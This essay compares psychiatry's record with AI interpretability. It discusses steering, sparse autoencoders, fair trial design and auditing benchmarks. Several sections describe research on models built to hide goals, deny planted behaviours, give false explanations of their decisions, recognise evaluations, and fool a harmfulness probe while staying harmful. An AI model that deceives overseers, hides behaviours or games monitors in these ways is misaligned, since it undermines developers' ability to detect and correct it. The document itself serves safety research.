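Training might teach a model to fool interpretability tools, a problem psychiatrists don't face when they scan a patient's brain after treatment. Developers can also test an intervention without recruiting 500 patients or waiting eight weeks for a result. These differences are large enough that psychiatry's disappointing record could be a poor guide to what interpretability will achieve. How good a guide it is depends on why psychiatry has progressed slowly and which of those reasons also apply to AI.

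### A diagnostic manual for computers

When Schulz and Dayan linked the two fields in 2020, they didn't rely on any likeness between brain cells and artificial neurons. They argued that anything that has to make choices in a complicated, changing world faces calculations too long to finish. It has to take shortcuts, and shortcuts go wrong in recognisable ways:

- An agent can work on the wrong problem. An anxious person may try to rule out every possible catastrophe. An imaginary AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the whole earth into paperclip factories.
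- It can be adapted to the wrong environment. In one experiment, a cup of food retreated from chicks at twice the speed of their approach, and came towards them if they walked away. Chicks approach food automatically, which normally serves them well but here kept them hungry.
- It can find the wrong solution to the right problem, for example by repeating an old habit after the rewards have changed, because planning afresh takes too long.

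Schulz and Dayan imagined a diagnostic manual for computers, modeled on psychiatry's DSM-5. It would include some conditions that people rarely have. For example, trading programs can shut down when they detect a sudden rise in buying and selling, which makes the market swing even more.

This way of thinking helps more with finding where failures come from than with treating them. Schulz and Dayan called reprogramming a network's weights directly "a fool's errand". They suggested instead changing what the system experiences, which is ordinary behavioural training, or resetting a few general quantities, such as how much it explores. Researchers have since used model editing to alter single facts through calculated changes to the weights, so Schulz and Dayan were too pessimistic about that. But a trait such as honesty is a much harder target than a fact.

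### Do language models get depressed?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took the comparison more literally in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. They started from a theory that a mental disorder is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, criticism makes someone feel guilty, guilt lowers their mood, low mood brings hopelessness, and hopelessness adds to the guilt. The illness can then outlast the criticism.

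A fairly small change in the strength of the links between symptoms can make the difference between a bad day and a long illness. Suppose the strength of guilt at each step is w times the strength of low mood one step earlier, and vice versa. Then t steps after the original cause has gone, a fraction wᵗ of their strength remains. After 25 steps, that is 0.4% if w is 0.8 and 78% if w is 0.99.

To look for such loops in twelve open language models, Lee and colleagues trained a special kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE). They used labelled sentences to tie twelve of its features to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. The main experiment went as follows:

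1. Ask the model 30 questions about the symptoms, and repeat them for 50 rounds. When it answers a question, show it the previous round's answers to the other 29 questions, but not to that one.
2. Steer the model with one symptom, such as guilt, for the first 25 rounds.
3. Stop steering, and see which symptoms are still active over the next 25.

Steering Qwen3-32B toward one symptom of depression activated the others but had much less effect on symptoms of mania. Many of the depressive symptoms stayed active after the steering stopped. Both the spread and the persistence were stronger in larger models. In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer normally. This instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active than when only one was, even after the researchers controlled for the overall level of activation. Larger models followed the instruction better in general,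 but the gap between the two conditions was wider. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern.

The persistence is less remarkable than it sounds, because the weights never changed and, once the steering stopped, only the text of the answers passed from one round to the next. A model that was just continuing a gloomy transcript in the same tone would also stay gloomy. Lee and colleagues reply that a preference for consistent text can't explain the resistance to instructions, because text with a single symptom is more consistent and should have been harder to correct. But a character with several matching symptoms may well be more vivid, and harder for a model to stop playing, than one whose only symptom is guilt. All twelve features were psychiatric, so the experiments don't show whether the traits of other characters, such as a pirate's habits of speech,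 would support one another in the same way. The researchers accept that they have not cleanly ruled out other explanations, and they don't suggest that the models suffer.

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, produced such patterns on purpose. Each of their 1,000 training examples for depression described an everyday situation, such as an invitation to a party, and four possible reactions, two healthy and two typical of depression. The model had to output the number of a depressed reaction and nothing else. Another 1,000 examples did the same for paranoia. Afterwards the researchers gave the models questionnaires designed for people and measured the probability of the symptomatic answers. These are the results for the Qwen models:

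| Trained to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reactions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed reactions | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid reactions | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Reactions at random | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative reactions of any kind | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training the models only on numbers changed how they wrote, which resembles emergent misalignment. To complete "I feel", one model trained on healthy reactions favoured "grateful", while its counterpart trained on depressed reactions favoured "tired".

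The model trained on general negativity scores almost as high for depression as the one trained on depression, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. The two models differ clearly only on the paranoia questionnaire.

In *Thinking computationally in translational psychiatry*, Yamamori and Robinson (2024) propose that an animal model of a disorder should share the computation that produces the symptoms, not just show similar symptoms. This is a good standard for AI models too. Lee and colleagues at least looked for a shared computation. Milano and Marocco did not look inside their models, and they defend this by pointing out that psychiatrists also infer illness from behaviour. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a treatment for depressed people would work on a "depressed" model, or the reverse. Any lessons psychiatry has for AI probably come from the difficulties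 its researchers had rather than from the illnesses they studied.

### Which of psychiatry's problems carry over

In *Functional neuroimaging in psychiatry and the case for failing better*, Nour, Liu and Dolan count more than 16,000 articles from three decades of research on brain activity in psychiatry. They write that none of this work has explained a single disorder and that scans of brain activity play no part in psychiatrists' decisions. In 2008, Dolan had predicted that imaging would lead to a more principled classification of mental disorders.

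Explanations for inconsistent brain-imaging findings in psychiatry include unreliable scans, results that depend on how researchers analyse the data, effects too small to detect without thousands of people, and diagnoses that may not correspond to anything in the brain. One pooled analysis of 556 patients with depression found unusually strong connections within a network that is active at rest, while a later study of 848 patients found unusually weak ones. Psychologists also designed most of their tasks to make everybody react alike, which produces clear results for groups but makes the tasks bad at telling patients apart.

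Most problems with access disappear in a language model. Chris Olah, an early interpretability researcher, writes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's, partly because researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.

Copying a model may be an even bigger advantage than recording from it. A developer can run the same request with a steering vector, with a prompt and with neither, and compare the three outcomes, whereas a psychiatrist can't try two drugs on one patient from the same starting point. The developer can then find out which treatment suits which case by counting outcomes over many requests.

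Interpretability researchers, like psychiatry researchers, can analyse their data in many ways. They choose the layer, the threshold and the random seed, and the features they find can depend on all three.

Psychiatry's record also looks worse than it should. *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry* (Dukart, Lotter and colleagues, 2026) mentions two illnesses that moved from psychiatry to neurology once doctors had reliable tests for them: Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and a brain inflammation caused by antibodies against the NMDA receptor. If disorders tend to leave psychiatry once they are explained, the ones that remain are the hard cases. Something similar could happen in AI. A developer who traces strange answers to a faulty line of code will fix the code, and probably nobody will count the fix as a success for interpretability.

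### Many causes, many effects

Dukart and colleagues argue that psychiatry's main difficulty is that one symptom can have many causes and one cause can lead to many symptoms. Researchers often suggest that autism involves an imbalance between excitation and inhibition in the brain. The imbalance could start in the chemical system that excites neurons or the one that inhibits them, or it could be the brain compensating for something else. Common scans can't distinguish these possibilities. The locations of different receptors also overlap. Maps of one inhibitory receptor and one serotonin receptor share about 80% of their variation across the brain, so faults in either could look the same on a scan but need different drugs.

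Sorting patients into subtypes has not solved the problem. Dukart and colleagues report that studies have divided depression into anywhere from 2 to 16 subtypes. A patient can also have several faults at once. If ten biological pathways can each go wrong independently, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of faults, far too many to treat as separate illnesses.

This problem does carry over to AI models. Milano and Marocco produced nearly the same depression score with two kinds of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the features behind emergent misalignment, longer training brought the behaviour back through other features. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o could make answers malicious on many subjects.

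Labels such as "deception" and "sycophancy" (flattery and undue agreement) probably each cover several mechanisms, much as "depression" does. A model might state something false because it is playing a character, because the user seems to want that answer, or because it is hiding a failed task. Suppose that of 1,000 answers labelled deceptive, 600 come from playing a character, 250 from pleasing the user and 150 from hiding failure. An intervention that stops 90% of the role-played falsehoods and nothing else would reduce deception by 54%. That overall result would look mediocre, although the intervention works very well on the mechanism it targets. A test made up mainly of role-play would make it look excellent and miss that it does nothing to stop the model hiding failed tasks.

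Developers have a better chance than psychiatrists of sorting such cases. They can suppress one suspected cause, run all 1,000 requests again, and note which answers change. This works best when each answer has a single cause. If two causes are each enough to produce a false answer, suppressing only one won't change it, so the developer has to test combinations. With ten suspected causes, that means up to 1,023 experiments on each answer, which is feasible for a computer.

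### What is harder about AI

Levodopa still works more than sixty years after its discovery because people's brains have not changed, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. An explanation of how one model comes to flatter its users may be out of date by the time anyone has tested a treatment based on it. Some findings transfer, such as the persona features that Vetter and colleagues found in several open models, and AI agents can repeat some of the work on each new model. But a developer can't assume that a steering vector, a layer or a list of features will carry over to the next model.

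AI developers also have better alternatives to interventions based on mechanism than psychiatrists do. Antidepressants fail many patients, so a treatment based on mechanism has plenty of room to do better. A developer who dislikes a model's behaviour can change the training data and try again the next day. Even if interpretability helps researchers understand models much better than psychiatrists understand patients, that understanding may add less to what they can already do.

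Patients in a trial may improve because they know doctors are watching them, but this normally happens in both groups, so the comparison is still useful. A model that recognises a test, however, may behave well with or without the treatment. The trial would then find no difference, even if the treatment had a large effect in ordinary use, or if neither the treated nor the untreated model was safe there.

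Developers also need their treatments to succeed more often than psychiatrists do. Schulz and Dayan pointed out that computers can make mistakes faster and on a larger scale than people. A drug that helps 60% of patients is a success, but if a model receives a million requests a day, a safety measure that fails on 1% of them fails 10,000 times a day.

Brains may even be easier to interpret in some respects. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* points out that widespread or lengthy computation costs the brain energy, which favours keeping each computation in one place, and that brain regions specialise to some degree. An artificial network needn't have either property. (The essay's optimism comes partly from the hope that people could build networks that do.)

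### Understanding a chip

Poor access to the brain is a plausible explanation for psychiatry's poor record. Researchers have never been able to record every cell in a patient's brain, repeat a moment exactly or undo an experiment. Where they could measure the relevant thing, as with dopamine in Parkinson's disease, treatment followed within a few years. Interpretability researchers can routinely do the equivalent of all three in AI models, so if this explanation is right, they should expect to succeed where psychiatrists didn't.

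The best-known evidence against this comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely. Because enthusiasts had photographed its wiring and rebuilt it in software, Jonas and Kording could record or disrupt any of its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

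"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For 186 transistors, it stopped only one game. These belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, which that game happened to need. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

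The researchers also found patterns with other methods, but these explained little. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When the researchers reduced the chip's activity to six components, some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them did not help the researchers understand how it processes information.

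Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they disable parts of a network or train probes on its activations. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the criticism to them and adds the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its nervous system since 1986 but still can't use it to fully explain the worm's behaviour. The paper describes interpretability methods as mapping correlations. That is unfair to methods that change activations and observe the result, but interventions can mislead too, as jamming transistors did.

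One reply is that a chip is a bad stand-in for a brain. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?*, a 2017 blog post, questions whether the brain works like a computer at all. A language model isn't much like this chip either. People designed the chip's circuits, whereas the model's came from training. Jamming a single transistor stopped every game 44% of the time, but removing a single neuron from a large model usually does very little. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial networks are better for testing neuroscience's methods because they resemble brains more closely.

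Jonas and Kording blamed their methods rather than concluding that such data could never explain the chip. They thought they would have done better if they had made the chip perform one operation at a time, or had known to look for circuits that add. Interpretability researchers can often do something like this. For example, the study of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John used a single narrow task and many sentences that differed only in the relevant details.

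The study also tested understanding rather than control. Someone who wanted to stop Donkey Kong and keep the other two games could disable one of the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed, without knowing what it does. But that transistor might well be necessary for a fourth game. Similarly, a steering vector found by trial and error could have unwanted effects on requests that its developer didn't test.

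In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) define understanding a circuit as being able to use a short description of it to find the smallest set of changes that produces a desired behaviour. They prove that no single procedure can do this for every possible system, even with complete access to how each one works. This doesn't rule out understanding a particular system, and they show how to do it for a few simple ones. Their definition also excludes replacing the whole system with one that behaves better, so a developer who retrains all of a model's weights may get the right behaviour without having shown any understanding.

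That may be good enough for a developer, and *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives a reason to expect it to be the usual outcome. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. The world is also full of details that don't follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, for example, and clowns often hold them. A network that knows millions of such details may have no short description, even though the code that trains it is often fewer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people who want to change a network will find it much more useful to know how it learns than to know its weights.

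Their argument is strongest against the hope of understanding a whole network. Doctors didn't need to understand the whole brain to use levodopa, and someone editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris needs to know about only a few layers. But they were probably right about which kind of knowledge has been more useful so far. OpenAI's researchers found the feature most responsible for GPT-4o's malicious answers, but a little ordinary training was enough to repair the model.

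## What evidence would show that mechanistic methods do better

The quick repair of GPT-4o doesn't settle which kind of method is better, because "better" can mean several things. A developer who wants a model to flatter less could compare methods on:

- size: how much the flattery falls;
- new situations: whether the fall holds in other languages, longer conversations and topics that nobody tested;
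- further training: whether it survives the next round of fine-tuning;
- side effects: what else gets worse;
- cost: the computing and staff time it takes to find the target as well as to change it;
- data: how many labelled examples the method needs.

Suppose a model flatters in 40% of its answers. One method lowers this to 10%, but the next round of fine-tuning raises it to 35%. Another method lowers it only to 20%, but it stays there after the same fine-tuning. A comparison made at release would favor the first method, even though the second leaves less flattery a month later.

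Real comparisons have had similarly mixed results. Heyman and Vandeputte's steering put more of a concept into a model's answers than prompting did, but made the answers less relevant. Using probes to reward a model was attractive mainly because it required few resources. Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favors their method, so they should name the most important measure beforehand and report the others too.

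### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

A change in an internal reading doesn't show that a mechanistic method does better. If a flattery feature becomes less active, the tool has reached its target, but users benefit only if the answers improve. Cardiologists learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, but patients taking them died more often than patients on placebo.

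A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra heartbeats. These can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a quivering of the heart that kills within minutes. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that it included 1,498 people who had had a heart attack in the past two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. After checking that the drugs suppressed the patients' extra beats, the researchers assigned 755 to one of the drugs and 743 to a placebo. They stopped after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm. A follow-up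 trial of a similar drug ended in 1992, also with more deaths in the drug group, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, although the drugs had suppressed the beats.

The usual explanation is that these drugs also slow the electrical signal, and a slow signal passing through scarred muscle can start a new and deadlier rhythm. Suppose suppressing the extra beats saves one patient in 100 and the slower signal kills six. The marker then improves in nearly every patient, but five more in 100 die. Similarly, when researchers trained language models against a fixed harmfulness probe, the probe's reading became perfect while the answers stayed harmful.

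Reasoning about mechanisms can also lead doctors to avoid a good treatment. Beta-blockers weaken the heartbeat, so for years doctors avoided using them for heart failure. Doctors now use them widely, and *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes this to unexpected trial results.

### What a mechanism adds to a trial

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what CAST shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives the standard reading, taken from Jeremy Howick, that statistical evidence is superior to mechanistic evidence when doctors choose treatments. Bennett Holman replies that this version leaves out the drug companies, which had a lot of money at stake. He sees the episode as a case of massive sponsorship bias and thinks it gives too little reason to prefer one kind of evidence to the other. Safety data from 1980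 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. If doctors trusted the drugs partly because of marketing, the deaths are weaker evidence of how far an honest reading of the mechanism would have misled them.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued more generally in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the treatment makes a difference. A trial shows what happened to one set of patients in one setting, and knowing the mechanism helps researchers predict where else it will happen. For example, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the CAST result, without direct evidence, from heart-attack survivors to people with thickened heart walls or inherited heart muscle disease. Nobody can run a trial for every kind of heart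 patient, so doctors have to judge which patients are similar enough to those in CAST. Knowing whether the danger comes from scar tissue helps them do that.

Developers have this problem whenever they replace a model. A trial on the old model doesn't show whether a fix will work on the new one, but an account of why the fix worked might. This seems a better argument for mechanistic evidence than anything about CAST's history. It still supports having both trials and mechanistic evidence, because the account can't be trusted until its predictions turn out right.

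### A fair comparison, step by step

A comparison that could settle the matter for today's methods would go roughly as follows:

1. People who don't develop any of the methods write a list of unwanted behaviours and say how to measure each one. They do this before anyone searches for features.
2. One team writes prompts, one fine-tunes and one uses the mechanistic method. All three get the same labelled examples, the same computing budget and the same number of attempts.
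3. Another team uses the mechanistic tool at the same strength, with the same tuning, on a target that should make no difference if the theory is right.
4. The mechanistic team writes down which behaviours will change, by about how much, and where the method should fail.
5. Evaluators score the answers without knowing which team produced them.
6. The evaluators score the models again in unfamiliar situations, and once more after every model has had the same extra fine-tuning.

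The first step prevents researchers from choosing topics that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) happens to represent well, as happened in some of the rebuttals to AxBench. A fair budget is harder to set. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but researchers can use one SAE for hundreds of behaviours, so they should report the compute used both with and without that training. Equal tuning means that the prompting team can try 14 prompts if the steering team can try 14 strengths.

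Evaluators who aren't told which arm a text came from may still be able to tell, because strongly steered text often repeats itself. Side effects cause the same problem in drug trials, and investigators sometimes ask patients to guess which treatment they had. Evaluators could also guess the arm for each text, and their scores would deserve less trust if they guessed well.

Without written predictions, a theory can survive almost any result. In *What is computational psychiatry good for?*, Browning, Paulus and Huys observe that researchers in biological psychiatry rarely refute a hypothesis, and that topics just go out of fashion instead. They think an underrated use of computational models is to make questions precise enough that an answer could be wrong.

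Their example is sensitivity to reward (ρ) and consistency of choice (β), two parameters that choices can't separate. The equations also suggest tasks that would separate them. If depressed people have trouble using what they have learned, they should choose erratically even when the experimenter displays each option's value, so there is nothing to learn. If rewards mean less to them, they should respond less strongly to a single reward even when they have no choice to make. Browning and colleagues think the evidence so far mostly favours the second explanation.

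A prediction about flattery could be just as specific. If a model flatters because it represents the user's opinion and later layers copy that opinion, then suppressing the representation should stop the model from agreeing with mistaken users. It should not change the model's answers to questions in which the user gives no opinion.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
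| The right target beats the wrong one, and also beats prompting and fine-tuning | Understanding helped, and developers should use the method |
| The right target beats the wrong one but not prompting or fine-tuning | The theory is probably right, but something simpler works as well or better |
| Both targets do equally well, and both beat prompting and fine-tuning | The tool is useful, but knowing the target adds nothing |
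| Neither target changes the behaviour | The theory is wrong, or the tool failed to change the target |

If a mechanistic method beat the alternatives by just as much when aimed at the wrong target, developers should still use it, much as psychiatrists use lithium without fully understanding how it works. But they should stop paying researchers to find targets for it, and its success wouldn't be evidence that understanding a model gives control over it. Before drawing these conclusions, developers would need to check that the target was in fact wrong, since changes at many places in a network can often alter the same answer.

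When neither target works, researchers can use an internal reading to tell a wrong theory from a tool that missed its target.

The mechanistic method could also have a larger effect but worse side effects, or do better only after further training. No rule can combine the six measures into a single score, because a hospital and a games company would weigh them differently.

### How many cases it takes

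Suppose a case counts as a success if the behaviour falls by an agreed amount without serious side effects. The mechanistic method succeeds in 65% of cases and the best alternative in 55%, which would be a valuable difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the number of cases in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 370. Four arms would need nearly 1,500.

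Developers can reduce the number of behaviours needed by copying a model and trying every method on the same case. Suppose both methods succeed on half of the behaviours and both fail on 30%. Only the mechanistic method succeeds on another 15%, and only the alternative succeeds on the remaining 5%. The success rates are still 65% and 55%, but about 155 behaviours are now enough, because developers test both methods on each one.

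The cases have to be separate behaviours or separate models. It's tempting to write thousands of prompts about a single behaviour and count each prompt as a case, but this is like testing a drug by taking one patient's blood pressure a thousand times. If researchers test k behaviours with m prompts each, the prompts are worth only about

km / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent cases, where c is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between behaviours. With 10 behaviours, 1,000 prompts for each and c = 0.3, the 10,000 prompts are worth about 33 cases. Ten times as many prompts would still be worth about 33. To reach 370, the researchers would need at least 110 behaviours, however many prompts they wrote.

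Few developers have a list of 110 well-understood faults, so researchers have begun training faults into models on purpose. So far, they have used these models mostly to test methods of diagnosis.

### Finding a fault by looking inside

Mechanistic methods need separate tests for diagnosis and treatment, because a tool that reveals a hidden fault may be no use for repairing it. If a developer examines a model's internals and finds that it is flattering its graders, the best fix may still be ordinary training.

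In an early test in 2025, four teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams that found the goal had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much examining the model's internals contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, and combining these produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a judge checked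 whether any was right.

| What the agent had | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write varied prompts, and none of them looks inside the model being studied. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

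Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four points on models with tougher training against confession. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) clearly helped in one case, where the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With either of two prompting tools, however, it discovered the bias in 15 of 16.

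Tools often produced good clues that the agent failed to use. For example, in a model that secretly wrote code to pass specific tests, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models reported faults they didn't have. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the same clues better.

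### When the model won't explain itself

Questioning should work less well on a model that gives false reasons for what it does. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models. Each had learned to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts it received. Some models had also learned to explain the rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the others.

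| Information | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plus SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact pushed the model towards yes or no. It was useful whether or not the model was honest, but when the model was honest, asking it for its reasons did slightly better. SAE features and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit.

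Zhong and colleagues also found out why some tools worked better than others. In the car-buying models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the SAE method, the figure was 0.1%. The weaker tools mostly revealed which facts the model had read, which the agent could already see in the prompt.

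The models may have been part of the problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the general abilities of the published *Pando* models. When they retrained 80 of them more gently, one of the internal tools, which translates activations into likely next words, improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. They also planted medical biases about gender, age and race in other models. Three internal tools all helped an agent find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. A tool's measured performance therefore depends partly on how the test models were made.

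### Planted faults and natural ones

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in text that anyone can read. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor using the tool, without seeing the training data, discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

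A gain of at least fourfold is impressive, though the auditor still failed more than five-sixths of the time. All the attempts were on one model with one motive, so they count as a single case in the sample-size calculation. The descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, and Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this tool and two others on faults that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The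 researchers tried three strong models as the agent, and none of the three tools improved any of those models' predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier because they leave something out of place. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, "moon" may show up in its activations during a conversation about cooking. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max". The agent can already see the name, but it needs to know that the name caused the mistake. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

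This test was narrow because the researchers didn't let the agent change anything, whereas a developer could try the edit. The result is still discouraging for cases where nobody can make a clean edit, such as deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same weakness in another way. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they used the autoencoder to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Its score on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving, even after changes that helped with most other tests. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.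 If so, better ways of reading activations won't reveal causes, and researchers will have to intervene.

They also found that Qwen3-8B dated books more accurately from the tool's descriptions than from the text itself. The model evidently contained information that it didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a strong investigator may learn by reading what the tool extracts from a weak model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing the differences in behaviour between two models did about as well as a method based on SAEs.

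### Practical tasks or full understanding

Results like these are partly why some interpretability researchers have changed their aims. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that the company's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a practical task that tracks a larger goal, tries the simplest methods first, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

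The team's main lesson came from its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. The researchers learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful, and more from testing them on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly didn't. The team still rates SAEs highly for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

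Google DeepMind's favourite example of success is a test in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising evaluations. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but with steering it was about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind presents this as proof that partial understanding can be enough. The result is good evidence that working on a model's internals can be useful, but weaker evidence that understanding gives control, because the researchers needed so little understanding.

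The obvious danger is that researchers get good at the task and lose sight of the goal. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now", which would score well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies more subtly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but argues that this risk affects all of it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile, arguing that researchers can't pursue understanding and benchmark scores side by side because the scores end up taking priority.

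Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the best-known defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares today's practical methods to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until it works. A programmer who does this can't say when the fix will stop working. Knowing why a fix works gives researchers a better chance of carrying it over to the next model, or at least of seeing the failure coming.

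Gao also argues that researchers can measure the ambitious programme's progress. They can disable everything outside the circuit they propose and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The circuit in the 2022 study of sentences about Mary and John had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that it trained from scratch to be simple. One person who replied to Gao's essay doubts that this approach can ever reach full understanding, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind.

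Others object to asking for practical results at all. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that produced results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

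A fair comparison could test part of Gao's argument. If understanding makes fixes last, the mechanistic method should do best in new situations and after further training, even if prompting or fine-tuning produces a bigger immediate change. Most comparisons so far have measured only the immediate change, so they would miss this advantage. The critic's point about Newton and Darwin is harder to test. A programme that may need another ten years can't win such a comparison now, and if current methods lose, its supporters can reasonably say they never expected those methods to win.
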